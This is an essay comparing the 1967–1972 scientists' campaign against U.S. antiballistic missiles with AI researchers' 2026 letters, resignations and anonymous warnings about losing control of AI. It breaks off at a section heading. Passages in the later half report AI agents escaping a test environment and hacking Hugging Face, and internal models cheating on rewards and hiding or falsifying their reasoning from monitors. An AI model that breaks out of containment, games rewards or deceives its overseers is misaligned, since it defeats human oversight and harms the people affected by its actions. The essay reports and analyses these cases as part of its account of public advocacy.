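# The 1967–1972 campaign against antiballistic missiles as a model for AI researchers' public advocacy

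## What was the campaign against antiballistic missiles, and how did it end?

Between 1967 and 1972, American scientists campaigned against Sentinel and Safeguard, two planned U.S. systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. The Johnson administration announced Sentinel in September 1967, and the Nixon administration replaced it with Safeguard in March 1969. Many of the campaigners had advised officials on these weapons or worked in government laboratories. They published articles, testified before Congress and spoke at town meetings near the planned missile bases. The government gave up the bases near cities in 1969, Congress funded only a few of the others, and in May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each side to two sites. The campaign is a well-documented precedent for AI researchers who now warn the public about their own field through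 open letters, testimony and resignations, though accounts differ on how much the scientists contributed to the outcome.

### What the missiles were meant to do

An antiballistic missile (ABM) is meant to destroy an incoming nuclear warhead. The American ABMs of the 1960s carried their own nuclear warheads and worked by exploding near the target.

Sentinel relied mainly on Spartan, a missile with a range of some 400 miles that could intercept warheads outside the atmosphere, at altitudes of up to about 100 miles. With that range, a dozen or so bases could cover the whole country. Spartan was vulnerable to decoys, however, because there is no air in space to slow light objects. An attacker could release balloons or strips of metal along with the warhead, and the defender would not know which to shoot at. The short-range Sprint accelerated fast enough to intercept a warhead already inside the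 atmosphere, where drag would have stripped away the light decoys. But a Sprint protected only the ground near its launcher, and Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, notes that covering the country's roughly 200 major urban areas with Sprints would have taken an impractical number of missiles.

So any defense of the whole population had to rely on Spartan, and therefore on telling warheads from decoys. Defending a field of missile silos was easier, because Sprint could do much of the intercepting and the defenders could ignore any warhead that was not falling toward a silo. Both defenses depended on a few very large radars, and an attacker who destroyed the right one could disable a whole site.

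### Why a defense might make things worse

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, spent much of the 1960s refusing the Army's requests to deploy an antiballistic missile (ABM) system. Spinardi gives three reasons. McNamara thought the technology was premature and that equipment deployed early would soon be out of date. Based on comparisons of casualties in a nuclear war, he also thought that spending on civil defense, or on getting American missiles through Soviet defenses, would save more American lives per dollar than spending on interceptors. And he feared an arms race between offense and defense.

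The arms-race argument was that even a defensive system could provoke a buildup. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to strike back after a surprise attack. A defense around one side's cities might be far too weak to stop a full attack but still able to stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike. If the other side's planners thought this was possible, they would doubt their deterrent and add missiles, or put more warheads on each one, until they trusted it again. The first side would respond in turn, and both would have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

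Soviet missile defense had already led to an American buildup of offensive weapons. The Soviet Union had put a rudimentary ABM system called Galosh, with fewer than 100 interceptors, around Moscow. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter on the campaign from a 1970s book about scientists as public advisers, Galosh gave the Pentagon an excuse to develop thousands of independently targeted warheads. The Congressional Record for the Senate gives a similar account of the Poseidon submarine missile, which the United States began developing in the mid-1960s to get through a nationwide Soviet defense that it expected by the end of the decade. In 1968 the Soviets stopped extending the Moscow system, their only one, but the United States went ahead with Poseidon.

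Donald Brennan, a supporter of missile defense and former president of the Hudson Institute, a private research center, told Time for its 1969 story *The ABM* that even a flawed defense would discourage an attack by complicating it. He denied that offense was still cheaper than defense, and thought that if both countries put defense first, they might easily agree to limit offensive weapons. Simon Ramo, vice chairman of the electronics company TRW, replied that he could wreck the system with a tenth of its budget.

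Scientists had raised the critics' objections inside the government before they reached the newspapers. In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) reviewed an earlier plan from the Army and Bell Laboratories. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) recounts from declassified files that the panel warned the system would push Moscow to build more missiles and better decoys, and recommended against deployment. McNamara accepted the basic argument. The scientists took their case to the public after they had won the argument inside the government and then seen the decision reversed.

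### From Sentinel to the treaty

In 1967, members of Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing for a system, China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June, and Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap." McNamara partly gave way. In a speech in San Francisco on September 18, he announced a "thin" system, named Sentinel, to stop the few crude missiles that China was expected to have in a few years. It would also give some protection to American missile silos and guard against an accidental launch. In the same speech, he argued that a heavy defense against the Soviet Union would be futile, warned that there would be pressure to expand the thin one, and conceded that the case for building even that was marginal. Opponents quoted the speech against Sentinel for years.

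In November 1967 the Army named the first ten areas it would survey for sites, and eight were near major cities: Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Detroit, Honolulu, New York, Salt Lake City and Seattle. Spartan's range made it unnecessary to put bases near cities. *Stopping Sentinel* traces the decision to John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, and his deputy Daniel Fink, and finds only one rationale for it, that city bases could later grow into the heavy anti-Soviet defense McNamara had ruled out. There was good reason to suspect this. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, told a secret session of the Senate in October 1968 that he regarded Sentinel as the foundation of a defense against Soviet attack. That December Foster told officials near Chicago that the system might "thicken."

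During 1968 the opposition spread from specialists to neighborhoods. In March the physicists Hans Bethe, who had advised the government on weapons since the Second World War, and Richard Garwin of IBM published the technical case against the system in *Scientific American*. By the end of the year residents of Seattle, the Chicago suburbs and the towns north of Boston were fighting the bases planned for their areas. Around Chicago, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research center, raised the alarm as private citizens, and the press came to call them the Argonne scientists. At a hearing early in 1969, which the U.S. Congress published as *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, one congressman said that the choice of a site near Chicago had surprised him, because he had understood from the House debate the previous July that the bases would not be near population centers.

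Nixon took office in January 1969 and ordered a review of strategic weapons. On February 6 his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel until the review was complete. On March 14 Nixon announced Safeguard. It was to have up to twelve sites, starting with two in Montana and North Dakota beside fields of Minuteman missiles, the land-based part of the American deterrent. Its main purpose was now to protect those missiles from a Soviet first strike. Defending the population against China or an accidental launch remained a later aim and required all twelve sites. The location and the official reason had changed, but Spinardi calls the technical difference between Sentinel and Safeguard slight.

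Three years of argument over funding followed. In August 1969 the Senate let the first two sites go ahead after Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tied vote. In 1970 the administration asked for a third site and for preliminary work on five more. The Senate accepted two more Minuteman sites and refused the four meant mainly to defend against China. In 1971 the Senate Armed Services Committee turned down a request for the option of a site at Washington.

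Meanwhile, the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since November 1969 in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). On May 26, 1972, they signed the ABM Treaty, which prohibited nationwide defenses and allowed each country two sites, one near its capital and one at a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviets kept their site at Moscow, and the Americans kept theirs at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Army declared the Grand Forks site fully operational in September 1975, and within days the House voted to shut it down.

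Three elements of this campaign bear on what AI researchers might do. The first is insider credibility, the trust critics gain from having worked on a technology or advised the people who decide about it. The second is public testimony, the critics' sworn statements in congressional hearings and their published arguments, which officials had to answer. The third is the local alliance between the scientists and the residents and officials who would have lived beside the missiles and could press their own representatives.

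### What can the campaign take credit for?

The retreat from the cities is the best-documented result. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that Laird's halt was meant "to pull the teeth of public criticism." Four days before the Safeguard announcement, Bryce Harlow, the White House liaison to Congress, told Nixon that Johnson's version had no chance in the Senate and that even a modified one would, as things stood, lose 58 to 42. A Defense Department analysis of newspaper editorials, which *Stopping Sentinel* cites from a February 1969 press report, found that papers that had backed Sentinel began to turn against it when the Chicago protests started, "led by a group of nuclear physicists."

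Part of the move would have made sense without any protest. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, argued that defending silos was technically much easier than defending populations, and Laird's department preferred that mission anyway. Kissinger also discussed the new plan in strategic terms in a March 5, 1969 memorandum to Nixon, writing about protecting the deterrent and the risk that a heavier defense of cities would stimulate an arms race. Still, a military preference for silos does not explain why the administration stopped work on Sentinel in its third week in office, before it had finished its review.

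It is harder to divide the credit between physicists and suburbanites. *Stopping Sentinel*, which is plainly sympathetic to the physicists, gives the most credit to the Argonne scientists in one place and in another attributes the result largely to suburbanites' rebellion against "bombs in their backyards." Both could be true of Chicago, where the scientists gave the residents their information and much of their argument. Around Boston, though, the residents led from the start, while many of the politically active scientists were busy in Washington. The scientists probably made the revolt earlier and better informed, but it is less clear that the revolt depended on them.

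Many of the campaigners did not see moving the missiles to remote areas as much of a victory. They opposed the system anywhere, mostly because of the arms race, and feared that the move would make a bad project politically safe. For a while they seemed to be right, since Safeguard got its first money five months later.

Laird's 1972 testimony is therefore important to the larger claim. On June 5, ten days after the treaty was signed, he told House appropriators why he had accepted it. *Stopping Sentinel* reports that, after some three and a half years of trying, he had concluded that Congress would never authorize the full Safeguard deployment. This is a strong admission from the man who had asked for the money. If he was right, the treaty gave up a twelve-site system that the administration could not have built anyway.

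Laird's testimony may overstate how early he had given up. He was defending an agreement that abandoned most of a program he had promoted, and he was using the occasion to ask for other weapons. In a conversation published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that Laird would not support ratification unless he got what he wanted on the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine. Earlier that year, the Department of Defense was still asking for money for four Minuteman sites and keeping open the option of full deployment.

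The earlier record still mostly supports Laird. In January 1971 he wrote, in a *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, that protecting the population required all twelve sites. By then the Senate had refused to go beyond the defense of missile fields. Kissinger summed up the muddle that same month: "We are building an area defense which we can't have."

Congress stopped the full system. Whether, and how much, the scientists influenced that decision depends on how well the other explanations account for it.

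The most obvious rival explanation is that Nixon wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip for arms talks with Moscow. He claimed this in his memoirs, and Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser who opposed the system, remembered Nixon telling him so just after the announcement. On this view, Nixon had planned the treaty all along, and the opposition was at most a nuisance. Spinardi doubts it, though he found no conclusive evidence in the archives. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on ABMs was probably not in the American interest. Nixon also kept pushing for population defense, the part that Congress liked least, which would be strange if he only wanted something to trade away. And the talks sometimes helped the system. In August 1970 the Senate narrowly approved the two extra Minuteman sites after a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram in which the chief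 American negotiator called expansion essential to the talks.

The talks explain why Moscow agreed, which no domestic campaign could. Burr's documents show the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, arguing in November 1969 that an ABM race would threaten both sides. American scientists had been making that case to Soviet colleagues for years at the Pugwash conferences, informal international meetings on arms control. Those conversations may have influenced Semenov's speech, but the Soviet government had its own reasons to avoid an expensive race.

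Cost and the Vietnam War are harder to separate from the campaign, because they shaped its audience. *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military* (Hunt, 2015) describes a defense budget under sharp attack from members of Congress and other critics who wanted the money for housing, education and Medicare, while the war affected everything the Defense Department did. Safeguard was an easy target at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Distrust of the military was also part of the protest. Alvin Saperstein, a physicist who campaigned against the Detroit site, told *Time* that he didn't trust the Russians or the Chinese, but didn't trust his own country's military to avoid disaster either. He said he would live with an ABM in his back yard if it worked.

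The general mood doesn't explain the timing. In 1969, *Time* asked why the uproar had come only then, when missile defense had been under discussion for many years and most of the objections applied to other weapons too. It answered that the Army had begun choosing sites and starting work, the neighbors had complained loudly, and skeptical legislators had few budgets left in which to stop it. Until then, Congress had typically voted more money for ABMs than the administration would spend. The Vietnam War may well have made senators readier to listen, but it doesn't explain why they listened to objections to this weapon in particular.

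The declassified papers have most strengthened the last explanation, that many people inside the government and its contractors did not think Safeguard would work. PSAC's panel said so in December 1969. The Army's missile defense agency doubted Safeguard's value in protecting Minuteman, and one Army analysis projected that the first two sites would save only 20 missiles in an all-out attack. In April 1970, executives of Bell Laboratories, the prime contractor, told the White House that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little.

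The system might have collapsed without the campaign because its own builders doubted it, but they kept those doubts private and the administration pressed on despite them. Laurence Lynn, the Kissinger aide who handled the ABM, worried that the Army's view would leak and strengthen the opposition, which makes sense only if there was an opposition able to use it. The campaign may even have contributed to the builders' objections. Nixon wrote on the memorandum about Bell, "my guess is that the real reasons are their scientists and P.R. fears." He had an interest in dismissing the technical objection, but he evidently believed that the public argument had influenced the contractor.

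Later writers differ mainly in emphasis. Burr cites both domestic pressure and the demands of the negotiations. According to the bookseller Ex Libris's summary, James Cameron's history *The Double Game* argues that an abrupt fall in public and congressional support in 1969 forced Nixon to give up the ABM. The diplomat Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation and whom Spinardi quotes, thought that the 1969 debate at first made Nixon support the system more strongly, but also showed him that political support would not last, which made him more willing to trade the system away.

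Garthoff's version fits the documents best. In March 1971 Nixon settled on a negotiating position that let the United States keep the four sites Congress had approved so far, so the American proposal matched what Congress had been willing to fund. Moscow called the proposal inequitable, and the two sides eventually bargained down to two sites each. The scientists influenced the treaty through the Senate votes on funding, which were close enough in 1969 and 1970 that almost any influence, including theirs, could have been decisive. A treaty of some kind was possible without them, because the Soviets wanted one, but Nixon probably would not have settled for two sites if Congress had been willing to pay for twelve.

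## What have AI researchers done in public so far?

AI researchers have warned the public about their own field mainly by signing open letters, by resigning and, in November 2026, by talking anonymously to a reporter. Most of the warnings concern loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. The signers of the early letters were largely academics and public figures, but by 2026 many of the people speaking up worked at frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

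### The letters of 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but the companies did not pause. That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which did not commit them to any specific action. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They wanted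 companies to drop contracts that forbade criticism, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and outside experts, and not to retaliate against employees who went public when those channels failed.

Taylor (2023) reported that more than 1,370 founders, executives and academics signed a letter in July 2023 rejecting the idea that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another of its own letters, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The signers included five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, but most of them could not say what was happening inside AI companies.

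### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier." The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). That evening, the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It showed 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. A total of 267 signers withheld their names. By August 12, the letter had 1,376 signers (Deseret News, 2026).

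The signers were unusually senior. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and several of its other co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety at Google. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, found only Musk's company, xAI, conspicuously missing. He also cited the researcher Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Those headcounts cover all staff, and the signers include a recruiter and an account executive, so it is hard to say what share of the researchers signed.

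The signers of the four-paragraph letter wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said society might need to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

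The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and did not say what the tools were. Some were more specific individually. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to be more open about their training runs and their internal use of models, and wanted governments to work out how to verify an international agreement. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, told readers of the letter that he wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

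Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks so many people signed it because it is vague. The drafters distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down, avoided the word "pause," and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might be. So people who consider a slowdown premature could sign alongside people who want one now. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down," while a colleague who signed as viemccoy said he was not in favor of stopping.

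Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the signers had given up too much. He compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and who open their joint statement by praising the commute it could provide. He also complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean the previous week's hacking incident or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get the signatures. Both seem right about the ambiguity, which limits what anyone can infer from the number of signatures. More than a thousand insiders agreed that the option to slow down should exist, which is a much weaker claim than that it is time to use it.

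Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the U.S. government. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) adds that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said on a podcast on the day of the letter that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

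In July 2026 the employees and their employers were both asking the government to act. The missile campaign had no equivalent. The Army and the Nixon administration defended Safeguard in public, whatever some of their experts thought in private, and the scientists clearly opposed them. An outsider could take the 2026 appeals as a sign that the worry was sincere and widespread, or as a way for the companies to look responsible without changing anything in the meantime.

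### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, was one of the Anthropic employees who signed in July. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8 he announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry.

Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said they were racing toward superintelligence that could improve itself, and that their own staff "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes the rest of his argument at length. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build superintelligence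 first. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack." He thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on how fast to proceed, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions."

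Coxon revealed no wrongdoing. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Supporters and critics have called him a whistleblower, but he rejects the word. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he sees himself as having said in public what AI researchers say to each other in private.

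Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). When Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, announced his departure in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. All three were better known in the field than Coxon.

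Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, replied the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him: "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The percentage is his personal judgment, and other researchers give much lower or higher numbers. His statement about the plan is more informative because it concerns his own team's work. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon, and Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

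*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu of California pushed an existing bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a human could use. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell."

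The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of hurrying, and the House had four working days left before the election. Many Democrats spoke of AI as an issue for 2027. One senior Democrat, who declined to be named, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

Promoters of AI have described Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated effort to win regulation that would favor the biggest companies. Coxon says that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at nonprofits that had long warned of catastrophe quickly amplified his posts, and some of those groups have funders with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. The Hindustan Times profile reports the suspicion of coordination without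 offering evidence of a plan, and allies who already agreed with his message could have repeated it without one.

### Amodei's essay and Altman's answer

On September 12, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier." He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In July he had asked only for the means to slow down.

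He proposed three steps:

- Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) gives the details: they would have desks, badges and company computers, could talk directly to staff, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable.
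- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, for which Amodei wanted an antitrust exemption from the U.S. government.
- Democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

Amodei compared that speed limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, which came from the same talks as the ABM Treaty, and thought it was barely achievable. The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic promised to adopt regardless of what others did.

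Altman answered the same day. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The next day he added that companies don't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Altman accepted the goal and the evaluators, while Musk mentioned no specific measures.

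In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) raised a different doubt. He observed that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives were making the risks worse, but he saw this as a reason for someone other than the industry to set the pace. Whatever Amodei's motives, the only part of his plan he could carry out alone would let outsiders watch Anthropic's work but would not by itself slow it.

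### Did the resignation cause the executives' statements?

The Hindustan Times profile says the worldwide alarm "all started with a guy nobody had ever heard of," and counts the executives' agreement among the results. This is fair for the public reaction, since Hubinger's reply and many of the lawmakers' statements explicitly responded to Coxon. Amodei also responded to him, at least afterwards. He told CNN, as Mint's *World has to work together* reports, that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and that Coxon had been criticizing the industry's pace rather than Anthropic.

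There is less evidence that Coxon caused the essay. Amodei does not name him in it. He says he changed his mind because AI progress had sped up since the middle of the year, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both developments predate September 8, as do Amodei's signature on the July letter and Altman's remark that the companies might have to pace themselves. Altman also wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks," which would mean the discussion began before the resignation. OpenAI had already stopped training its newest model for a little more than two weeks because its agents were behaving in unintended ways.

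Amodei also didn't offer what Coxon had asked for. Coxon wanted pacing agreements and possibly a temporary ban on more capable models, while Amodei's one firm promise was about evaluators. If Amodei had been giving way to Coxon, one might expect his promise to be closer to what Coxon wanted.

Both men were most likely reacting to the same events, since Coxon also cited the Hugging Face attack. The resignation may have made Amodei publish sooner or write more bluntly, and it certainly gave him a larger audience. But the only evidence that it influenced the essay is that the essay came out four days later. A draft dated before September 8 would settle only part of the question, because Amodei could have sharpened it afterwards. Historians of the missile campaign can read the memorandum in which Nixon's congressional liaison counted the votes against him, but for September 2026 there are only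 public posts, interviews and dates.

### The anonymous account of November 2026

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. Some of the people she spoke to about those debates worked outside the two companies, so the number is not a count of dissenting employees.

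Her sources said that recent advances had made the unreleased models difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They partly blamed reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, because a more capable model also gets better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have relied on monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. The sources said that the most advanced internal models now showed less of that reasoning, and that some hid it or wrote a misleading version for the humans checking it.

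The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was technical and fixable, some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and others discussed keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company had delayed the start of training on a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied her sources' description of the models.

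The responses came quickly, mostly from Democrats. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona called for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now," and drew the comparison with nuclear weapons himself. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to leave the matter until the next year, as many in his party had proposed in September. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress had to step up, and Sanders again demanded a pause. Kelly's examiners are close to what Amodei and Altman had already promised to accept voluntarily, whereas Sanders wanted Congress to stop the work.

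IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Casar saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees." The report could not meet that request, because a committee can invite Coxon or Hubinger to testify but not employees whose names it doesn't know.

About a week later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2," this time with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The evaluators had been a voluntary promise in September, and by December Amodei was proposing to require them by law. The Axios report may have contributed to this change, but he had been moving in that direction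 since at least July.

### What an audience can learn from each

A mass letter shows its audience how many insiders agree and how senior they are. After July 28 it was much harder to claim that only a few eccentrics at the AI companies worried about losing control. The signers also learned this about one another. Schulman wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge," meaning that each person now knows that the others share the concern and know that he shares it. Common knowledge matters when everyone is afraid to slow down alone.

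But a signature is weak evidence of how worried the signer is. Signing was probably safer in July than in 2024, since Anthropic's chief executive signed and OpenAI endorsed the letter, though nearly a quarter of the first signers still chose to hide their names. A lawmaker also could not tell from the letter alone whether its signers wanted anything to change that year.

A warning about AI is more likely to be sincere when the person giving it resigns. AI companies have talked about the dangers of their products for years, and skeptics have suspected them of doing so to advertise how powerful those products are. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares two months before they were due to vest, and said he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a warning that hurt OpenAI would cost him money, so those shares give little reason to doubt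 his sincerity.

The researcher who quit was sincere, but he could still have been wrong or unusual in his views. Hubinger's reply was important because he was senior, was responsible for the work in question, and had no obvious reason to embarrass his employer. Without him and the other colleagues who agreed, readers would have had only one young man's description of what everybody else believed.

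Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's reach partly to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centers earlier in the year, and partly to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right either. In July he had been one of more than a thousand names, and few people had noticed. By September his warning was starker, but he was also easier to write about, as one person who had given something up.

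Mills's anonymous sources described how particular unreleased models had behaved in tests, which neither the July letter nor Coxon's posts did. But readers can't assess these sources, so they have to trust the reporter's judgment, without knowing how many of the sources had tested the models themselves and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. Anonymity also makes it hard to answer a denial. For example, when Axios published a separate story the next day about views inside Anthropic on handing decisions to AI, Amodei called the suggestion that he shared them "absurd" under his own name, and any source who disagreed would have had to come forward to argue with him.

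These forms of public advocacy work best together. The Axios report was more believable because Coxon and Hubinger had already said similar things on the record, and Coxon was more believable because so many colleagues had signed in July.

### Why the missile scientists seldom had to resign

Most of the leading critics of the missiles kept their jobs, probably because few of them worked for the organizations building the system. Hans Bethe was a professor at Cornell, and Richard Garwin worked at IBM. Members of the President's Science Advisory Committee advised the government part-time and earned their living elsewhere. The Argonne scientists who criticized Sentinel at town meetings did depend on federal money, but their laboratory was not developing the system, which was a project of the Army and Bell Laboratories.

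When an AI researcher says that his own company's product might kill everyone, people ask why he is still building it. Coxon answered that question by resigning. Nobody could ask Bethe the same about Sentinel, because he wasn't being paid to build it, though he had worked on nuclear weapons, which was part of why people listened to him. He also didn't have to quit in order to speak, because he and Garwin could base their main argument, about decoys in space, on physics they were free to publish in a magazine.

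Staying also let an adviser keep seeing what the government was planning, an advantage that a researcher who leaves an AI company quickly loses. By late November, when Mills's sources were describing the newest unreleased models, Coxon had been gone for eleven weeks and presumably knew little about them first-hand.

The closest counterparts to Coxon and Hubinger in the missile debate are the scientists at Bell Laboratories, who were building the system. But Bell kept its doubts private, and people like Bethe and Garwin, who did not work for the contractor, made the public case against the missiles. The AI researchers who have spoken out since July 2026 are much closer to the Bell scientists' position than to Bethe's, but they have been far more public about their doubts than Bell was.

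## Why were the missile scientists believed, and do AI researchers have the same standing?

People believed the missile scientists because they understood the technology, had seen some of the secret evidence, did not depend on the missile program for their living and took care to get their facts right. A critic can have one of these qualities without the others. AI researchers at the frontier companies know their technology well and see more of their employers' plans than outsiders do. But many of them own shares in the companies they criticize, and their most alarming claims are forecasts that nobody can check yet.

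Pollsters have measured how worried Americans are about AI, which is different from whom they trust. *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a June Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Some respondents may have believed Coxon, and others may have feared for their jobs without having heard of him. Because the polls can't settle how much standing the researchers have, it is easier to compare the reasons the researchers give people to believe them.

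### Knowing the technology

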